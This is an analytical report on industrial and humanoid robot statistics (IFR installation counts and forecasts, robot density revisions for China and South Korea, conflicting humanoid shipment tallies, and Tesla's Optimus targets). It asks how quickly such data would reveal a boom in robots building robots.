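| Electrical and electronics | 83,000 | 96,400 | 13,400 |
| Everything else | 100,100 | 100,000 | about 0 |
| All industries | 295,000 | 354,000 | 59,000 |

The rest of Chinese industry, taken together, didn't install more robots than the year before. Installations changed sharply in some of the smaller categories. Food and drink manufacturers installed 37% fewer robots after an 86% rise in 2024, and textile manufacturers installed 92% fewer. One or two large projects can probably cause swings like that in a small category.

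China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) links the growth in the car industry to continued investment in electric vehicles and smart manufacturing. The 44% rise in metal and machinery is harder to explain. This category includes companies that make industrial machines, so it is one of the first places to look for signs that robots are starting to build the equipment for more robots. But it also covers steel, nails and metal furniture, and a single year's growth could have many causes. Worldwide, the same category grew by 16% in both 2023 and 2024, with no sign of explosive growth.

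There is little evidence that advances in AI caused the 2025 increase. In its statement on China's strategy, the IFR expects wide use of AI with traditional industrial robots to take another five to ten years. It usually attributes demand in China to an ageing population, labour shortages and government policy. The survey can't show whether AI caused the increase, because suppliers report the type of robot, the country, the industry and the application, but not why the customer wanted it. A boom caused by better AI would look much the same in these figures as one caused by subsidies for electric cars.

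The increase itself is probably genuine, rather than a result of the Chinese alliance gaining members and so reporting more robots. Foreign suppliers' installations in China grew by 27% in 2025, against 15% for Chinese suppliers, and accounted for more than half of the increase. A change in the alliance's membership couldn't have caused their growth.

### The IFR's forecasts

The IFR publishes a forecast with each edition. According to Müller, it combines economic conditions, technological progress and the opinions of leading robot makers, large users and national associations. Its record since 2023 is mixed:

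| Edition | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | close to 600,000 in 2023 | 541,302 |
| 2023 | 600,000 in 2024 | 542,076 |
| 2023 | 718,000 in 2026 | now forecast at 655,000 |
| 2024 | 541,000 in 2024 | 542,076 |
| 2025 | 575,000 in 2025 | 603,000 |

The first three entries come from the IFR presentation, Robohub's *World Robotics 2023 report* (2023) and IFR's *Foreword WR Industrial Robots 2023* (2023). All three were too optimistic, as annual installations did not reach 600,000 until 2025.

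The 2024 edition's forecast of worldwide installations was almost exactly right, partly by luck. Müller expected 276,000 installations in China and more than 50,000 in North America, but the actual figures were 295,000 and about 43,500. The overestimate for North America partly offset the larger underestimate for China.

The miss for 2025 is the most instructive because the forecast came when nearly three quarters of the year had passed. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), published on 25 September 2025, predicted that installations would grow by 6% that year, but they grew by 11%. Its total was only 5% too low, even though it predicted only about half the growth that occurred. The IFR thought growth of about 10% was achievable in China, where installations grew by 20%.

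An older forecast did worse over a longer period. IFR's *Robots China breaks historic records in automation* suggested that robot sales in China could grow by 15% to 20% a year from 2018 to 2020. Installations across Asia were slightly lower in 2020 than in 2017, so growth in China almost certainly fell well short of that rate.

The IFR currently forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026, up 9%, and 806,000 in 2029. It adds that there is "no indication that the long-term growth trend" is ending. It has written nearly the same sentence in every edition since 2023, and has been right so far. But forecasts that rely on the judgement of people in the industry tend to extend the recent trend, so an ordinary forecast is not evidence against explosive growth in installations. The 2023 and 2025 editions also missed by roughly 5% to 10% even for the year in which they came out, so an outcome 5% above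 forecast would not be a sign that such growth had begun.

### How late the survey would show a boom

Suppose factories install robots at a steady rate of 655,000 a year in 2026, and that from 1 January 2027 the rate rises smoothly, doubling every year. After t years it is 2^t times the 2026 rate.

The installation rate doubles over 2027. It averages 1 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.4, times the old level, so factories install roughly 945,000 robots that year. If the IFR keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish that total in September 2028. The true rate at the start of that month, 20 months into the boom, is 2^1.67, or about 3.2, times the old level.

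| Report published | Year covered | Installations in the report (millions) | Actual yearly rate at publication (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 2026 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| September 2028 | 2027 | 0.94 | 2.1 |
| September 2029 | 2028 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| September 2030 | 2029 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| September 2031 | 2030 | 7.6 | 16.6 |

The September 2027 report would look normal, with installations up 9% as forecast, even though the boom was already eight months old. The next report would show growth of 44%, the largest rise in the series since 2014. But installations also rose 31% in 2021 without a boom following, so a cautious reader might want another year of data. By the time that data arrived, factories would be installing robots at more than six times the old rate.

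Anyone who waited for three successive doublings of the annual total would wait until September 2031, when the true rate would be about 25 times what it was before the boom. The 2027 total wouldn't count as a doubling, because the rate was still low for much of that year, so the three doublings would be the totals for 2028, 2029 and 2030.

In this example, every report from September 2028 onwards is out of date by the same factor of about 2.2, equivalent to a delay of nearly 14 months. Eight of those months pass between the end of the year and publication. The other six or so arise because an annual total averages over the whole year, so it reflects the rate near mid-year.

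The month a boom starts also matters. If the doubling began in July 2027 instead of January, the 2027 total would be only about 10% above the old level, roughly the same growth as in 2025, and nobody would have reason to notice it. The first alarming figure would come in September 2029, when the true rate would already be 4.5 times the old one.

Faster publication would help a little. The IFR already releases some preliminary results. On 18 June 2026, according to IFR's *Press Releases*, it put US installations for 2025 at 38,000, up 11%, which was close to the final figure. If it also published the world total in mid-June, the true rate in the January example would by publication be about 2.8 times the old level, instead of 3.2 times.

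Preliminary totals are less accurate, but still accurate enough to show a boom. In August 2025 the IFR's president told a conference in Beijing that world installations had fallen by 3% in 2024 (Liu, 2025, *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline*). The final figure, published six weeks later, was a rise of 0.1%. An error of three percentage points can make a small rise look like a small fall, but it would hardly matter beside growth of 44%.

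A more serious problem is that the early figures don't always cover China, the country that matters most. According to Liu, the Beijing speech included a Chinese count for 2024 of about 290,000 robots, close to the final 295,000. But when the IFR released its US result in June 2026, it had not yet published a preliminary Chinese count for 2025. The Robot Report, a trade publication, relayed only the IFR's estimate that Chinese installations were about ten times the American number. That implied roughly 380,000 robots, about 7% more than the IFR eventually counted.

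## National robot density

China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025, but it also employs roughly nine times as many factory workers. Robot density adjusts for this difference by dividing the number of robots by the number of people in manufacturing:

robot density = robots in operation ÷ people employed in manufacturing × 10,000

A country with 20,000 robots and a million factory workers has a density of 200 robots per 10,000 workers. The robot count is the IFR's operational stock, which for most countries is the number installed over the past 12 years. The worker counts come from many offices. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1000 employees* lists the Bureau of Labor Statistics for the United States, the labour ministry for South Korea and the statistical yearbook for China, along with international sources such as the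 OECD.

The IFR released robot densities for 2025 on 12 November 2026. South Korea ranked first at 1,066, followed by Singapore at 873 and Germany at 469. The world average was 152. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) lists Sweden fifth at 392 and Denmark sixth at 352. China ranked 19th at 193, according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* (2026).

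The table compares these figures with those for the two previous years, as the IFR first published them. The 2023 column comes from the IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), and the 2024 column from an April 2026 IFR release.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
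| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| European Union | 219 | 231 | 240 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

In most rows, robot density rises by a few percent a year. The figures for China, South Korea and the world change erratically, in ways that changes in the number of robots can't explain.

### How China fell from third to 22nd

China fell from third in the world in robot density in 2023 to 22nd in 2024, although its factories installed 295,000 robots in between, because the IFR revised its count of Chinese manufacturing workers. The IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* (2024) put that workforce at about 37 million. For the next edition, the IFR switched to updated figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics. It didn't state the new workforce in its release, but about 2 million robots at a density of 166 robots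 per 10,000 workers imply some 120 million workers, more than three times the old number.

The old figure probably covered only part of Chinese manufacturing, perhaps the larger urban employers. At least one outsider had noticed the problem before the correction. In the blog post *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, ameliakmichael calculated the workforces implied by the IFR's densities, because the IFR doesn't publish its employment estimates. The implied Japanese workforce was 10.1 million, close to the OECD's 10.5 million, and the American one matched official statistics, but the Chinese one looked far too small. A reader later commented that the IFR's April release had partly confirmed the argument.

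The correction also overturned the well-known claim that China passed the United States in robot density in 2021. IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022) had put China at 322 that year, and ITIF's *China Surpassed the United States in Industrial Robot Density in 2021* (2023), a commentary from an American think tank, repeated the claim. On the new basis, the United States was at 274 in 2021, and China was still below 200 four years later.

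The industry observers quoted in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) took the news calmly. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International called it "a change, a correction, a re-assessment". He welcomed the better data but expected it to affect how people discuss China as a robot power. Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, a North American trade group, said China was likely to advance quickly from its lower position. Later figures support his prediction. China's robot density grew 16% in 2025, compared with 5% for the United States. At those rates, China would overtake the United States in about five years.

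The estimated number of robots in Chinese factories and the pace of installation were about the same before and after the correction, so nothing in the factories themselves justified either the earlier excitement or new complacency.

### The world average and South Korea

The Chinese correction also lowered the world average from 162 to 132, although the world's stock of robots grew 9% that year. Dividing the stock by the published density gives the workforce each average implies. The 2022 stock figure is from IFR's *Global Robotics Race*.

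| | Robots (millions) | Published density | Implied workers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.90 | 151 | 258 |
| 2023 | 4.28 | 162 | 264 |
| 2024 | 4.66 | 132 | 353 |
| 2025 | 5.08 | 152 | 334 |

The implied workforce grew by 89 million in 2024, and the new Chinese data account for about 83 million of that.

The rebound to 152 is harder to explain. The stock grew 9% again, but the average rose 15%, which would mean the world lost about 19 million factory workers in a year. The regional figures don't fit a 15% rise either. Density rose by 10% in Asia, 5% in North America and 4% in the European Union, and a world average can't easily rise faster than the averages of all its largest regions. The IFR probably changed some of the employment data again, or the set of countries in the average. The IFR calls 152 "a new peak" in its summary, which is true only if it disregards the 162 it published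 for 2023.

South Korea's density rose 21% in 2024 and fell 13% in 2025, but neither change can have come mainly from a change in the number of robots. Korean factories installed about 30,000 robots in each of those years. If they had installed that many every year for twelve years, the stock would be about 360,000, and another 30,000 would raise it by 8% at most. For the stock to fall 13%, the IFR would have had to retire about 75,000 Korean robots in 2025. Those robots would have been installed in 2013, when the whole world installed fewer than 180,000. The most likely cause is a change in the employment data, as it was in China, but the IFR does not explain the fall in its summary, which describes South Korea as the undisputed leader.

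Earlier editions contain similar breaks. IFR's *Robot Race* ranked Singapore first in the world for 2019, with a density of 918. In the April 2026 release, Singapore's density is 818 after growing 13% a year since 2019, which implies a 2019 density of about 440. The Robot Report put Asia's 2020 density at 134, but the growth rate in the latest release implies about 98.

Growth rates taken from a single edition are much safer than those calculated from the headline figures of successive editions, because the IFR has presumably applied one method to every year within an edition. In the November release, growth between 2020 and 2025 is 147% for China, 47% for Asia, 35% for the European Union and 24% for North America.

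### More robots or fewer workers

Even with perfect data, a rise in density can have two causes. For small changes:

growth in density ≈ growth in robots − growth in workers

Take the country with 20,000 robots and a million factory workers. The table shows what different changes do to its density.

| | Robots | Workers | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Factories add 10% more robots | 22,000 | 1,000,000 | 220 |
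| 9% of workers leave | 20,000 | 910,000 | 220 |
| Robots and workers both double | 40,000 | 2,000,000 | 200 |

In the third row, density rises 10% although nobody has bought a robot. A recession could easily cause this. Factories dismiss 90,000 people and leave some robots idle, but the idle robots are still counted. A newspaper could then report record automation even though the country's factories were producing less than the year before.

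The last row matters more for an industrial explosion. If AI first made factories so profitable that owners expanded their workforces and robot fleets at the same rate, production could double without changing robot density.

China's 16% rise in robot density in 2025 seems to have come from new robots. Its factories added 354,000 to a stock of about 2 million, an increase of up to 18% before retirements, so density could have risen that much with little change in the workforce. The cause is less clear in the EU, where density rose to a record 240 in a year when installations fell. New robots may have outnumbered retired ones, or manufacturing may have lost workers, and the density figure doesn't show which.

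### Small countries and empty factories

Singapore ranks second largely because it has few factory workers. A country with 200,000 factory workers would need about 17,500 robots to match Singapore's density of 873, and one new electronics plant with 2,000 robots could raise its density by nearly 100. China installs 17,500 robots in 18 days, but it would need more than 10 million to reach 873, twice as many as the whole world has.

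The ratio stops being informative in a factory with almost no staff, and it is undefined in one with none. A plant with 1,000 robots and ten people has a density of one million robots per 10,000 employees. If five people move to another site, the density doubles to two million, although the plant's machines and output haven't changed.

National figures would take longer to reach this point, because ordinary factories would still employ millions of people. If the country in the table built 50 such plants, it would add 50,000 robots and 500 workers, and its density would rise from 200 to about 700. The robot count would show the same proportional increase, from 20,000 to 70,000. Density would add no further information, and errors in the worker count could make it less accurate.

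A high robot density also doesn't show where robots could start building robots. NewsTomato's *로봇 강국 '민낯'…쓰는 건 '1등', 경쟁력은 '꼴찌'* (2026) reports a Korean research institute's assessment of industrial robot makers in six countries. South Korea, which leads the world in using robots, came last with 72.9 points, while Japan scored 95.5, Germany 88.4 and China 79.4. Only about 44% of the core parts in Korean robots are made in the country. An expansion that requires mass-producing robots would more plausibly begin in China, which ranks 19th in density, than in South Korea.

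### Adjusting for wages

A robot that replaces a well-paid worker pays for itself sooner, so rich countries should have more robots per worker even if their managers are no keener on automation. In his work for ITIF, Robert Atkinson has tried to correct for this with a wage-adjusted density, which compares a country's robot density with the density its manufacturing wages would predict.

A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to put to work and replaces two people. Where a factory worker costs $50,000 a year, the robot pays for itself in a year. Where a worker costs $10,000, it takes five years. Suppose these payback times predict densities of 300 in the rich country and 60 in the poor one:

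| | Predicted density | Actual density | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Poor country | 60 | 150 | 2.5 |

The rich country has more robots per worker, but the poor one has adopted far more robots than its wages would justify. The reason could be subsidies or an unusual concentration of carmakers and electronics plants, which buy many robots in every country.

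This measure could in principle give a useful hint about AI. If better software let robots do many more jobs, factories would start buying them in places where wages had been too low to justify the expense, and actual densities would rise above the predicted ones. But an analyst who recalculated the predictions each year from that year's data would miss a worldwide rise, because the predictions would rise too. Any error in the original density also carries over into the adjusted measure. With the old employment data, China's score would have been more than three times too high.

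### Dating a change

Density is a poor tool for finding out when a change began because it is based on the stock of robots, which changes slowly, and is published even later than the robot totals. The IFR published its robot totals for 2025 in September 2026 and the densities seven weeks later. The 2024 densities came out more than six months after the totals and 15 months after the year ended.

Revisions limit density's use as an early warning more than the delay does. In the earlier example of a boom that starts in January 2027, the world's robot stock would grow by 12% or 13% in the first year, and density would rise by the same amount if employment held steady. But the published average rose 15% in 2025 without any such boom, and it fell 19% the year before while factories were adding robots at the usual pace. Nobody could distinguish the first year of a real boom from changes like these.

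Density is much better for comparing how far industries or countries have automated at a given time. The IFR can calculate it for a single industry, such as carmaking, which avoids comparing a country with many car plants to one with many textile mills. Samantha Mou of Interact Analysis told Demaitre that markets with high density tend to grow more slowly than those with low density.

That makes density useful for judging how much growth would be ordinary catching up. With its current workforce, China would need about 5.6 million robots to match Germany's present density, some 3.3 million more than it has. That difference is more than five years of worldwide installations at the 2025 rate. Chinese factories could therefore buy robots much faster than they do now for several years without exceeding the density German factories have already reached.

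## Counting humanoid robots

Humanoids are still a small share of all robots, but their numbers are growing far faster than those of industrial robots. Humanoids are also harder to count. Published totals for 2025 range from about 7,000 to more than 20,000, partly because organisations define humanoids differently and partly because some counts miss certain companies.

### The first IFR survey

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) first collected humanoid figures in early 2026. It invited every supplier to report by 9 March and promised never to reveal an individual company's figures or publish a ranking. It reported about 7,000 sales for 2025, counting only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres.

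Under the IFR questionnaire, a humanoid can have either legs or wheels, although the written definition describes two legs as typical. A torso with two arms on a wheeled base therefore counts as a humanoid, but a single arm on a similar base does not, even if a factory could use it for much the same work.

Makers report smaller humanoids separately. They also state whether each model is for industrial, professional or consumer use, whether customers rent it, and whether it works without teleoperation. These details would be more useful for early warning than the total, but the IFR left them out of its press release.

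Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that the IFR leaves out consumer and military humanoids and classifies medical robots separately. Leaving out military humanoids could become important because demand in an industrial explosion could come partly from rival states buying weapons.

### Why the totals for 2025 differ

Four market research firms published higher numbers: Omdia (reported in Fortune, 2026), Counterpoint Research (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, 2026), IDC (2026) and Interact Analysis (*Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited*, 2026).

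| Organisation | Humanoids in 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | about 7,000 | Sales of machines above 140 cm |
| Omdia, in Fortune | over 13,000 | Shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Installations |
| IDC | over 18,000 | Shipments |
| Interact Analysis | over 20,000 | Production |

Height probably explains much of the gap between the IFR's count and the others. The two largest makers, AgiBot of Shanghai and Unitree of Hangzhou, each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025. Unitree's main model, the G1, is about 130 centimetres tall, which is below the IFR's height cutoff. Without Unitree's machines, Omdia's total falls to about 8,000, close to the IFR's figure.

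The ranking of manufacturers also depends on which humanoids are counted. The Shenzhen company UBTech counts a humanoid as full-size only if it is over 160 centimetres tall, is not remote-controlled and is not a toy. By that definition, UBTech led the world with 1,079 sales in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). AgiBot and Unitree each sold about five times as many humanoids of all sizes.

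The IFR also excludes consumer humanoids, whatever their height. These include some of the cheapest models, such as the Bumi, which the Chinese company Noetix sells for under $1,600. The IFR may also have missed some suppliers, because it does not scale up its figures to cover companies that didn't respond. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) puts the number of humanoid companies at more than 300.

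The difference between shipping a robot and installing it should also matter, but these figures don't clearly separate the two. Counterpoint called its 16,000 robots "installations" in January. In August it forecast more than 50,000 "shipments" for 2026, which it described as 210% growth. That implies a 2025 base of about 16,000, so Counterpoint seems to use the two words for the same thing. Interact Analysis counts production, so its total could include robots still in storage or that never left the maker.

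The research firms agree fairly well about AgiBot and Unitree and disagree mostly about other makers. Omdia's total leaves at most about 3,000 robots for those makers, while Interact Analysis' total leaves about 9,000. This disagreement is a problem for early warning because a company that suddenly began mass production would probably start among the small makers that the researchers know least about.

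### The counts for 2026

Counts still differed in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares tallies by Counterpoint Research (2026), a Chinese industry alliance, and Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm whose figures GDN Online also reports. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives IDC's total, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives IDC's figure for AgiBot.

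| January to June 2026 | All makers | Growth on a year earlier | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | about 275% | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | nearly 300% | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 432% | over 8,600 | |
| Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | | | |

A broader definition can't fully explain the difference between IDC's and Counterpoint's counts, because IDC's total is higher but its figure for AgiBot is lower. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot cites Counterpoint's figure of 9,700 shipments and says it had produced a total of 20,000 robots by September. Counterpoint's figures for AgiBot since the start of 2025 add up to about 19,400, which is consistent with that total. But Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot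 makers explained* (2026) cautions that many market estimates rest on what the companies report, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

Counterpoint reported more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives the makers' shares. The table converts Counterpoint's shares into approximate numbers of robots and compares them with the quarterly average for the first half.

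| Maker | Average quarter, first half | Third quarter | Share of third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 4,850 | 4,600 | 28.8% |
| Unitree | 3,500 | 4,200 | 26.1% |
| UBTech | 500 | 3,150 | 19.8% |
| Galbot | 550 | 800 | 5.0% |
| All others | 1,850 | 3,250 | 20.3% |
| Total | 11,250 | 16,000 | 100% |

UBTech accounts for more than half of the increase. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped slightly fewer robots than in an average quarter earlier in the year. Counterpoint links UBTech's gains to a new series of lifelike robots for dealing with visitors. So a single company's product launch can change the world total by about 25%, just as one large project can distort a small country's industrial robot figures.

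### How fast the numbers are growing

Growth was extremely fast in 2025, but the exact rate is uncertain. Interact Analysis estimates that production rose tenfold, from under 2,000 robots in 2024. Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* reports that IDC estimates shipments rose about sixfold, which implies a 2024 base of about 3,000. If Interact Analysis had also started from 3,000, its tenfold rise would have been less than sevenfold. The 2024 base is so small that a difference of a thousand robots, which is trivial for the physical economy, greatly changes the growth rate.

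In the most extreme case, UBTech reported that sales of its full-size humanoids rose by 35,866% in 2025, which works out to a starting point of three machines in 2024.

The rates for 2026 are more informative because they start from a larger base. Based on Counterpoint's totals, makers shipped roughly 10,400 humanoids in the second half of 2025 and 22,500 in the first half of 2026, so shipments doubled in about five and a half months. Between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter, the doubling time lengthened to eight or nine months. This may be the start of a slowdown, but two intervals are too few to tell, and many orders may be seasonal.

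Comparing figures from different sources can exaggerate growth. Setting the IFR's 7,000 for 2025 beside Counterpoint's 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026 suggests that sales rose more than fivefold with a quarter still to go. In Counterpoint's figures alone, the monthly rate roughly tripled.

The market researchers have a clear advantage in speed. Counterpoint published its third-quarter count about two months after the quarter ended. The IFR took almost nine months to publish its total for 2025, and by then makers were shipping humanoids at about four times the average 2025 rate.

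Even so, humanoid output could grow explosively for years without much effect on total robot production. Suppose humanoid output doubles every year from 50,000 in 2026, while industrial robot output grows by 7% a year from the IFR's forecast of 655,000. Combined output would grow by only about 14% in 2027 and 38% in 2030, and growth would not reach 50% until 2031. A humanoid count could therefore signal a boom several years before the combined total would. It could also give a false alarm, because output of many new products doubles each year for a few years and then stops doubling.

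### What banks and researchers forecast

Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, Reuters reports. The 2026 forecast now looks too high. Makers shipped 38,000 in the first nine months, so they would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. The forecast would still be hard to meet under a broader definition of humanoids. The Chinese alliance's count for the first half was about 36% higher than Counterpoint's, and raising the nine-month total by the same proportion would still leave about 38,000 robots to ship in the last quarter.

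Smart Analytics Global forecasts that makers will ship 60,000 humanoid robots this year, which would require them to ship 22,000 in the last quarter. To reach Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000, they would have to ship about 12,000, fewer than they shipped in the third quarter.

Forecasts for 2030 are further apart. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million. In April 2026, IDC predicted more than 510,000, and in September it raised its forecast to more than 750,000. Interact Analysis expects annual shipments for real-world applications to pass 700,000 only by 2035.

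Earlier forecasts were far too low. In 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* forecast shipments of 38,000 in 2030. Makers reached that number in the first nine months of 2026. Omdia now thinks annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune. A count above forecast is therefore poor evidence of an industrial explosion. Forecasters had little data to work from, and shipments have already reached one forecast level four years early without humanoids building any significant number of robots themselves.

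Bank of America's forecast would require humanoid shipments to almost double every year from 2026 to 2030. But if industrial robots followed the IFR's trend, combined output of humanoid and industrial robots would grow by less than 30% a year. Even the most optimistic of these forecasts for 2030 falls well short of the threshold of three successive doublings in total robot output.

### Who buys humanoids

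In its release, the IFR says the 7,000 robots it counted are "intended for commercial and professional applications beyond R&D and entertainment", but its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many went to research institutions or AI developers. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the release describes what the makers designed the robots for, and Bieller describes what the buyers did with them. Her account is the better guide to how much work the robots do, and it fits the other evidence. Interact Analysis found that customers put only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025, or roughly 2,000 machines, to real-world use. IDC found that more than 85% were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

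Research laboratories buy humanoids to study walking, balance and manipulation. Data collectors record people guiding the robots through tasks such as folding clothes, and use the recordings to train AI models. Entertainment companies rent them for shows. Reception robots greet or guide visitors, and AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 machines in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026.

Entertainment, data collection and research together took more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Reception and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehouses and logistics 5%. Manufacturing, warehouses and logistics together accounted for about 4,000 humanoids. At the rate the IFR forecasts for 2026, factories would have installed about 80 industrial robots for each of those humanoids over the same six months. Carmakers, among the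 keenest early customers, had single- or double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants, Bieller said.

Figures from Smart Analytics Global seem to contradict this. TechNode (2026) reports that, by the firm's count, industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. The discrepancy is most likely due to the word "commercial", which could cover a robot dancing at a shopping centre as well as one selling medicine in a pharmacy. A reported rise in commercial use is therefore weak evidence that factories are using more humanoid robots.

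Revenue shares can also mislead when compared with unit shares. Manufacturing and logistics brought in 23% of humanoid revenue in 2025, by Counterpoint Research's estimate, and accounted for 18% of units in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint says both sectors' shares of shipments rose, so the lower second figure doesn't indicate a decline. Factory models probably cost more than the small robots that laboratories and performers buy, so they make up more of the revenue than of the units.

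Growth in the third quarter came mostly from robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops, according to Counterpoint data reported in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Industrial use was still mainly experimental, and Counterpoint expects it to expand more noticeably in the first half of 2027. A theme-park robot doesn't help build other robots, but making it gives the manufacturer practice in mass production, and the same assembly lines could later supply factories. Using robots to collect training data is more closely linked to automation, since better data might finally make the robots useful. A shift in the mix towards factories would therefore be a stronger warning than another doubling of the total.

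### Robots that makers keep for themselves

Sales figures omit robots that companies build for their own use, and Tesla has built its Optimus humanoids largely for its own plants. Counterpoint attributes nearly 5% of 2025 installations to Tesla, or almost 800 robots, while Omdia, according to Fortune, estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most. Analysts may differ on whether a robot moved from one Tesla building to another counts as an installation.

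Some counts deliberately exclude robots that companies make for their own use. Morgan Stanley forecasts annual shipments of 446,000 humanoids in China by 2030, but according to a news item from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), this covers only external sales and excludes prototypes, pre-order trials and robots for internal use. Excluding them makes sense for investors, who want to know the size of the market, but it is the wrong choice for detecting robots that build robots.

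The IFR's questionnaire has a similar gap because it covers robots at customers' sites, which leaves out those a manufacturer keeps for itself. The manufacturer could still choose to report them, but the marketing help the IFR offers is of little use if it isn't selling robots.

The resulting error could become very large. A maker might build and sell 20,000 humanoids in one year, then double production every year while still selling only 20,000 a year and putting the rest to work in its own factories. Three years after the first, it would be making 160,000 a year and would have kept a total of 220,000, more than four times as many humanoids as Counterpoint expects the whole world to ship in 2026.

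A fleet of that size would be hard to hide completely. Employees, suppliers and local officials would know about it, and a listed company would probably tell its shareholders. But outsiders would then have to rely on the company's own account of how many robots it had and what they were doing.

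## Announced humanoid production targets and what was delivered

Humanoid makers often announce production targets a year or more before building the robots. These targets could give earlier warning of a boom than counts of finished robots, but only if companies usually come close to meeting them. Tesla's record is the easiest to check because its chief executive, Elon Musk, has set dates and quantities for the company's Optimus humanoid for years, and several of the deadlines have passed.

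### Tesla's targets for 2025 and 2026

Musk presented the idea for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in 2021, with a person in a costume standing in for the robot. In April 2024 he said that Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and that other companies would start receiving them in 2025. By July he had postponed both dates by a year (Morris, 2024).

On an earnings call in January 2025, Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year (transcript in Steiner, 2025, *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*). He thought Tesla would probably miss that number but make "several thousand", and he was confident that those would be doing useful things by December. After that, he hoped to multiply production by ten every year, or at least by five. Starting from 5,000 robots, fivefold annual growth would take output past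 100 million a year in a little over six years.

*Elon Musk says Tesla aims to build 10,000 Optimus robots this year* (2025), from the electric vehicle news site Electrek, also reports that Musk described one production line for 1,000 robots a month and another for 10,000. A new version of the robot, launching in 2026, would then be built at 100,000 a month. Tesla would also begin selling robots to other companies in 2026.

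At a staff meeting in March 2025, Musk set the target at 5,000 robots for 2025 and 50,000 for 2026. Investing.com's *Musk* (2025) adds that he said Tesla already had enough parts for 10,000 to 12,000. In April he still promised thousands by the end of the year, but *Elon Musk says Tesla will have ‘thousands’ of Optimus robots* (McKenna, 2025) reports that Chinese export controls on rare earths were holding up production.

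Tesla has not said how many humanoid robots it built in 2025, and outside estimates are far below the target. Omdia puts Tesla's share at 1% of about 13,000 humanoid shipments, or roughly 130 robots (reproduced in Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Counterpoint's estimate is almost 800. Electrek (2026) found no evidence that Tesla had built even hundreds, and noted that Musk didn't answer when asked on the January 2026 earnings call how many there were.

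Musk said on that call that Optimus was still in research and development and was not in use in Tesla's factories "in a material way" (AllMind transcript, *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*). He expected no significant production until about the end of 2026, which effectively dropped the target of 50,000 for that year. Electrek reported that he declined to give a new 2026 target when asked in April.

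### The start of production at Fremont

Tesla started mass production of Optimus in 2026, in the building it had announced. In January, the company said it would stop making the Model S and Model X and use their space in Fremont, California, for an Optimus factory. PYMNTS's *Tesla Bets Future Growth on Optimus Robots and Autonomous Vehicles* puts the factory's long-term capacity at a million robots a year. Tesla ended production of the two cars in early May.

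Tesla is much more cautious in its written updates to investors than Musk is in speech. The factory table in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives a yearly capacity for almost every product already in production, but only a dash and the word "Construction" for Optimus. Tesla cautions under the table that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate, and its car figures show that the difference can be large. It had capacity for more than 125,000 Cybertrucks a year, but in the second quarter it built only 8,822 vehicles of all models other than the Model 3 and Model Y, a yearly rate of about 35,000.

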